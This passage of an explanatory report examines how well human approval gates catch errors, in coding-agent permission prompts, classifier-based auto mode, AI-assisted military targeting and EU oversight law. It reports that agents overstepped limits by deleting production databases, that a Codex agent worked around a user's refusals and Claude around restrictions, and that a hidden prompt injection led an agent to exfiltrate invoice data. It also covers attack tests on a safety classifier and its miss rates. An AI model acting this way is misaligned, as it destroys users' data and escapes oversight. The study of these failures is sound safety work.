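| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 17.3 | 16% |
| Classifier | 89% | 2.2 | About 800% |

If prompts reassured an organisation enough that it let its agents take 16% more actions, it would be no safer than without prompts. The classifier's users submit about 25% more code changes. If their agents also took 25% more actions, or 1,250 instead of 1,000, the classifier would let through 2.8 errors, still far fewer than the testers did at 1,000. Agents would have to take nearly eight times as many actions before the classifier let through as many errors as prompts do now. Such an increase is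 large but conceivable, because auto mode is designed for agents that work for hours unsupervised, and the number of code changes may understate how many more actions they take.

The testers' catch rate of 13.6% applies only to sessions with prompts, and a quarter of sessions start without them. If dangerous commands are equally common in every session, the overall catch rate is about 10%.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting production data. This agrees with the test result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison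 would also mislead if the safety systems flagged one mode more readily than the other.

### What the prompt shows

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

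The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests, for 960 decisions in total. The first display, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" directly above the buttons.

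| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around consequences added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The consequence display did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence display.

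Decisions took about twice as long with the consequence display as with the plain prompt. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few programmers would accept this delay for every command, and the rest could turn the prompts off.

Even with the plain prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped, even though two-thirds of the unsafe requests they saw looked harmless on their own and Anthropic's were clearly dangerous. But the volunteers only had to judge requests, and half of those were malicious. Anthropic's testers were trying to code and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to normal work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Their study is therefore better evidence about which display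 helps than about how many errors people would catch in practice.

### Reports from users

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The title refers to "YOLO mode", the popular name for letting an agent run without prompts. Failures of user approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not convey what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

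Among losses with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. These percentages do not describe coding agents in general, because people rarely post about an agent that asked permission and then followed instructions. The reports also can't show how often a prompt prevented a loss. They do show that when user approval failed, it was mostly because no one was reviewing the actions, and better wording on the prompts would not have helped in those cases.

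In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

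These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate, unless people are much more careful at work than Anthropic's testers were. Some people may sincerely believe that they read prompts carefully while missing most of what matters. The two groups were different, so this is only weak evidence of false reassurance, but it is one of the few cases where people's beliefs about a gate can be compared with a measure of what it catches.

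The survey also offers some evidence that safeguards make people willing to allow more, which is sensible only if the safeguards work. More than 80% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 55.1% were more willing when other safeguards limited risky actions.

Three-quarters of respondents checked requests to change or delete files, or to gain greater access, more carefully than other requests. Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Asking people to set rules in advance may not work as well. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants' own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions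 than case-by-case approval or review by a model. When participants could set a rule to "ask", they mostly did, and then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

A refusal does not always stop an agent either. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued in another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had set. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

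### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for Claude Code on every plan. According to Anthropic, most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches skip it because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip it because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

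The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. As a result, it can't always determine where something came from. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job, for instance, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

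The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter is set to err toward blocking, and a second stage reasons about each blocked action before deciding. The table shows why Anthropic uses both, based on 10,000 actions by its employees and 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something harmful beyond its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
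| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With both stages, the classifier rarely interrupts ordinary work, but it misses more than twice as many harmful actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent interruptions lead people to turn the checks off. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so its performance may have changed. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier would let through 3.4 of the 20 wrong actions in the earlier example instead of 2.2.

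In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. A user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history. This weakness would have mattered at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev had told the agent not to touch the live platform but had also just agreed to the "destroy" command. His earlier instruction might have led the classifier to block the command, but any gate that mainly checks what the user wants will have difficulty catching the user's honest mistakes.

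The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks is an average, and some users will see many more. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, companies need to list their own code repositories, storage and web domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Until they do, the classifier can misclassify an ordinary upload to a company's own storage as a leak.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Asking the user is reasonable when the classifier is too strict, but it also lets people approve actions that were rightly blocked. Anthropic's testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. Users who know the agent has just been blocked three times would presumably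 look more carefully, though Anthropic gives no figures on this.

Anthropic has now designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes the rule closer to a prohibition than to an approval gate.

Outside testers have tried to defeat the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode through hidden instructions, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only about 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest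 models even without such a safeguard.

Cursor, the code editor in which the PocketOS deletion happened, has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can read project files before deciding, which helps when a harmless-looking command runs a dangerous script. But Cursor's figures measure how often the system interrupts people, not how many dangerous actions it stops, so they have the same weakness as an approval rate.

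A narrower kind of automatic check tracks where the contents of each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built one and compared it with automatic approval of every request. The check reduced the number of malicious test runs in which agents carried out harmful actions from 52 of 120 to 6 on one model, and from 58 to 7 on a second. The agents also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 instead of 104 on the first model and 106 instead of 110 on the second. But the check depends on a complete record of what the agent has done. When parts of that record were missing and the check blocked every uncertain case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

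Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own test found that people miss most dangerous commands, but users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they do better when reading one important change closely than when answering the 60th prompt of the afternoon. Grigorev has adopted a similar rule. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and carries out every deletion himself.

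### Limiting and undoing the damage

A sandbox restricts which files or networks a command can reach, so it limits the damage even if nobody recognises the command as dangerous. But Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes are often too strict for legitimate work and too permissive about what happens inside them. They can stop an agent from running tests or building a project. Many coding tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that includes the project folder also does not stop an agent from deleting the project.

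Sandboxes are also of little use if the agent can reach something valuable outside them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a password-like token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab, of the hosting provider Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which one to choose. With a token limited to a test environment, the agent could not have deleted the database, however it interpreted its task. After his own loss, Grigorev also concluded that an agent should have no route to live data, although he decided that full separation was too much trouble for a one-person project.

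Someone who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume at once. Railway had built the delay for people, and the agent used the route meant for programs. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that, after the incident, the company extended the delay to direct requests. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, which had disappeared from the customer's view along with the database.

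This kind of delay makes wrong actions less harmful but doesn't stop any of them, so its catch rate is zero. The formula leaves out the reduction in harm. A delay also requires less of people than a prompt, because they only have to notice that their data is gone rather than recognise the mistake before it happens. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where it was known when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately. Many of the others noticed later, possibly after a 48-hour limit would have passed.

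Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to files on the user's own computer. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately, so the agent sees the new version while the original stays as it was. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together, and only the user can decide whether to keep them.

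In 8 of 11 test tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, the agent using YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent left them, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as usual (99%) and interrupted the user less.

The final review is still an approval gate, and a user given a long list of changes could accept them all without reading them, as Harris County's judges did with long sets of findings. But one review at the end of a task is more like approving a plan than answering a stream of prompts, so people may take it more seriously. YoloFS protects only files. It could not have restored Grigorev's database or PocketOS's, because both were on another company's servers.

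Backups can do that if the command that deletes the data can't delete them too. Grigorev now keeps copies that neither Terraform nor the database controls. Every night a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. He had never fully tested his backups before the loss.

Leaks of secrets, which can't be undone, made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. YoloFS therefore still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files such as private keys. If these requests are rare, people will probably read them more carefully than routine prompts. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had grown tired from 50 prompts, so making prompts rarer is unlikely to be enough on its own.

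## Human approval of AI-suggested military targets

Armed forces also have a person approve a machine's suggested target before a strike, and deaths from a mistaken strike cannot be undone. An American strike planned in advance goes through several checks before anyone fires. The table simplifies the Pentagon's general targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60.

| Step | What people do | Error it should catch |
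|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Analysts propose a target and assemble the intelligence on it | A target with no military value |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff check that the file is accurate | A wrong location or outdated information |
| Validation | Planners and lawyers compare the target with the commander's aims, the law of war and a list of protected sites | An unlawful target, such as a hospital |
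| Weapon choice | Specialists estimate the harm to civilians nearby | Excessive civilian deaths |
| Approval | A commander authorises the strike | Whatever the earlier steps missed |

AI is mostly used in the steps near the top of the table. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military, combines surveillance with other intelligence and helps staff draw up lists of proposed targets. The commander at the bottom of the table must be satisfied that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive for the military advantage. The attacker must also have done everything feasible to verify the target. Commanders usually judge these matters from the file their staff prepared, not from the raw intelligence. When a target appears suddenly, such as a missile launcher that is about to move, all five steps may take only minutes.

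### The rule in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

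The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often read it that way. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined. American officials have defended that flexibility because shooting down an incoming missile allows much less time for deliberation than bombing a building. But the directive sets no minimum review time, does not list what a reviewer must see, and does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Whoever authorises a strike must use "appropriate care", but the directive does not specify how much care that is.

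The directive is also about weapons, and Maven does not fire anything. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. If a program recommends a site and an officer orders a missile strike on it, the stricter rules for autonomous weapons do not apply, however heavily the officer relied on the program.

There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update instead. At about the same time, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

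### Lavender

The best-known account of rushed approvals in Israel's war in Gaza is *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him about a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly junior ones. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

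According to the officers, the main check in those seconds was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The army had reportedly examined a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. The check could at most catch the women flagged by mistake, and most of the people flagged by mistake would be men.

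The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. This is partly compatible with the officers' account, since analysts can use a database as a target list and may not have followed the rule when they were busy. The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from individual officers rather than a log of decisions, so it is weak evidence of the average review time. The 37,000 figure is the number of people the system marked, not the number officers approved for attack.

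### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

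Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the school stood on the border of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school also had its own website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it. There is little doubt that the United States carried out the attack, although it has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

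In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, had not adequately verified it, and knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission asked to meet American officials but received no reply, so it reached these conclusions without their evidence.

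The explanations of how the school became a target come from unnamed officials:

- **Old intelligence.** Two sources told Reuters in March that the people who prepared the target files appeared to have used outdated information. Bloomberg's sources later said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relates. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development software, and officials passed over them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
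- **Too much trust in Maven.** Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff put too much confidence in what it recommended. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

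The last two explanations describe different failures. Staff who trust a recommendation too much don't look for problems, whereas officers who disregard a warning have been alerted to one. Both failures may have occurred, among different people. But if CNN's sources are right, automation bias is at most part of the explanation, because software flagged a problem and people overruled it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude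 had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

The Pentagon has released almost nothing from its investigation of the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that investigators began interviewing service members in March and that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release the report. Newsweek found that it was still unpublished on 26 November. Until it is published, nobody outside the government can establish who approved the target or what they saw when they approved it.

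### Eighty-six seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single team that approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. That sounds damning, but it depends on assumptions that are almost certainly false. If k teams work in parallel and review n targets in T seconds, each target gets

T × k / n

seconds of one team's time. Here n includes the targets that reviewers rejected, which also took time.

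| Teams working in parallel | 1,000 reviewed, all approved | 2,000 reviewed, half approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Work done before the war matters even more, because American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. If ten teams had spent eight hours a day on 1,000 targets for the month before the war, each target would have received 2.4 hours. Someone must also have approved the school as a target before most of the day's strikes, because the missiles hit it on the first morning. The 24-hour total is therefore a poor guide to how long anyone spent on that target.

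Some evidence does suggest haste. Officials reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. CNN's sources said the targets that needed re-vetting went onto the strike list shortly before the attack. Bloomberg reported that Maven also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. To prove haste, an investigator would need to know how many teams there were, when each last checked the site, and whether one commander had to approve the whole list personally, which would have left at most 86 seconds per target.

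Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises and aimed to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. About 20 people using Maven could do work that took roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split the 1,000 decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This is the pace some commanders hoped to reach in an exercise, not a record of the war in Iran.

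More time would not necessarily have saved the school. A reviewer who spent an hour comparing Maven's recommendation with the military's own database would have found that both listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The owner of DataTalks.Club had the same problem when he approved a "destroy" command without knowing that the list it used had changed. Spending five minutes on the school's website or a recent satellite image would probably have helped more than spending an hour on the military's records.

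### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Psychologists have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes when the contrary evidence is in front of them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

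The students caught about 35% of the wrong instructions. At that rate, if 1,000 targets included 20 wrong ones, 13 would get through. The experiment does not prove that people do worse overall with a computer's help, because this figure covers only cases in which the computer was wrong. But armies keep a human in the process for those cases.

Professionals can also trust automation too much. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When an automated warning falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots who shut down the engine did so even though other instruments showed it was running normally. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Naming an officer as responsible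 may therefore help less than choosing officers who take the responsibility seriously.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested people's decisions in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Because the advice was random, following it could only make a fairly accurate person less accurate.

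These participants were volunteers with no real lives at stake, and they saw the images so briefly that it was sensible to doubt their own memory. A targeting officer has a file, colleagues and usually more time. Experience with AI also matters. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to follow it too readily. Those who knew almost nothing tended to distrust it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore reduce the problem, though a short course could conceivably make it worse.

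Both automated weapons systems and their human operators have made fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

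### What the officer's approval adds

Human approval serves a legal purpose regardless of how many errors it catches. The law of war imposes duties on people, and a court can try a commander but not a program. A person may also know things that no database contains, such as that a building has a new owner. The public rarely hears when an officer removes a mislabelled clinic from a target list, whereas a destroyed school becomes news around the world. The public record therefore makes human review look worse than it is, just as the surveillance court's 99% approval rate did not show that it had sent some applications back for changes.

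That argument deserves considerable weight, but it cannot establish that officers refuse many bad targets. An army could test whether they do by planting errors in exercises, such as a school labelled as a barracks. Exercises with Maven would suit this test.

The argument that human approval mainly certifies the machine's list rests partly on accounts like those of the Lavender officers and Bloomberg's sources, who describe something similar to the Harris County judges' signing of prosecutors' findings. It also rests on the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that his forces used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. If that war's 11 days yielded 1,100 targets, the total was 22 times a normal year's. If the share of errors stayed the same, reviewers would have to catch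 more than 95% of them to let through no more than a normal year's list contained before review. AI may have had a lower error rate than analysts, but the rate would have had to be far lower to offset the increase in targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that AI leaves people less time to intervene.

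The responses to Minab also suggest how human approval can make a practice seem legitimate. Amodei, Pentagon officials and the retired general David Petraeus have all stressed that a person makes the final decision. This is a fair answer to the claim that Maven launched the missiles itself, but as an answer to the charge that reviewers checked too little, it has the same weakness as the Supreme Court's appeal to safeguards in *McCleskey*. Nobody appears to have measured how many people it reassures.

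### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts get more publicly available information, and the military has strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes bring in evidence from outside the target's file, so they address the apparent cause of the mistake better than a longer review of the same file would.

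But Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, and a flag works only if people act on it. CNN's sources described officers who went ahead despite warnings. A stricter design would keep a site off the strike list until someone had recorded a recent check of what the building is used for. Like the ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors, this rule would depend on a date that is easy to check. It would prevent strikes on some legitimate targets when a fresh check was impossible. Under pressure, staff might also enter a date without doing the check, as the nurses in Copenhagen ticked items that nobody had said aloud.

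## Laws that require human oversight of AI

The Pentagon lets commanders decide how much human judgement a strike needs. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about human oversight of the civilian systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess asylum claims, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training,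 authority and support.

These rules cover what overseers are able to do, not how well they do it. They don't require a person to approve each decision, and Article 14 neither sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch nor requires anyone to measure that share. Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Some organisations already treat the duty as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

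Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition on street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each catch half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get through. But where the requirement seems disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

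None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new copies of an old design. Public authorities' older systems must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could use an older hiring program for much longer.

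### Decisions made "solely" by machine

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, such as when national law permits the automated decision. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) explains that safeguards must then apply, including a right to human intervention.

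Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which can give an organisation a reason to add a person who does almost nothing. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 loan applications a month. If no person is involved, the bank needs an exception and must provide the safeguards. If an employee confirms each refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. Spending ten seconds on each refusal would take less than three hours a month, while a proper 15-minute review of each file would take 250 hours. If the law treats both kinds of review alike, the bank has an incentive to choose the quick one.

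European regulators and judges have tried to stop companies from avoiding the limits on automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer. Data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A purely nominal reviewer is therefore a legal risk. But a refused applicant rarely knows how long anyone spent on the file, so the bank may never have to defend a ten-second review.

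The AI Act largely avoids this problem. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that some listed systems can still be exempt on other grounds, provided they do not profile people. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

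### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many governments have adopted similar rules. Green collected 41 documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial risk assessments used in American criminal justice and in screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

He found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies, such as the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. A third group, such as a 2020 Washington State law that allows government agencies to use face recognition, requires the human contribution to be "meaningful".

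Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of these roles. People often accept an algorithm's wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Lawmakers seldom cited evidence that oversight works. When they did mention research, they usually expressed reservations, mostly about people relying too much on algorithms.

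He then argues, much as the Steikers do about courts, that the policies legitimise faulty systems. A government that would otherwise have to reject an unreliable tool can adopt it because an official will check the results. This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it covers only what the policies require. Without the policies, some governments might have used the same tools with no human involved.

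Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would publish this document and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a public review. Under his proposal, human oversight would not make a tool acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

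This proposal is itself a procedural safeguard, and agencies could learn to produce justifications that nobody reads closely. But it would require evidence that outsiders could check, such as how many planted errors the overseers caught. An article in The Parliament Magazine also calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

### Experiments with hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of the largest tests of human oversight of AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

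The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers under time pressure. In the other, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so the professionals had a financial reason to choose well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

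In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The study also compares the achievements of the applicants they chose with those of the applicants the AI preferred.

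| Who chose | Lending: average points repaid | Hiring: average sums completed |
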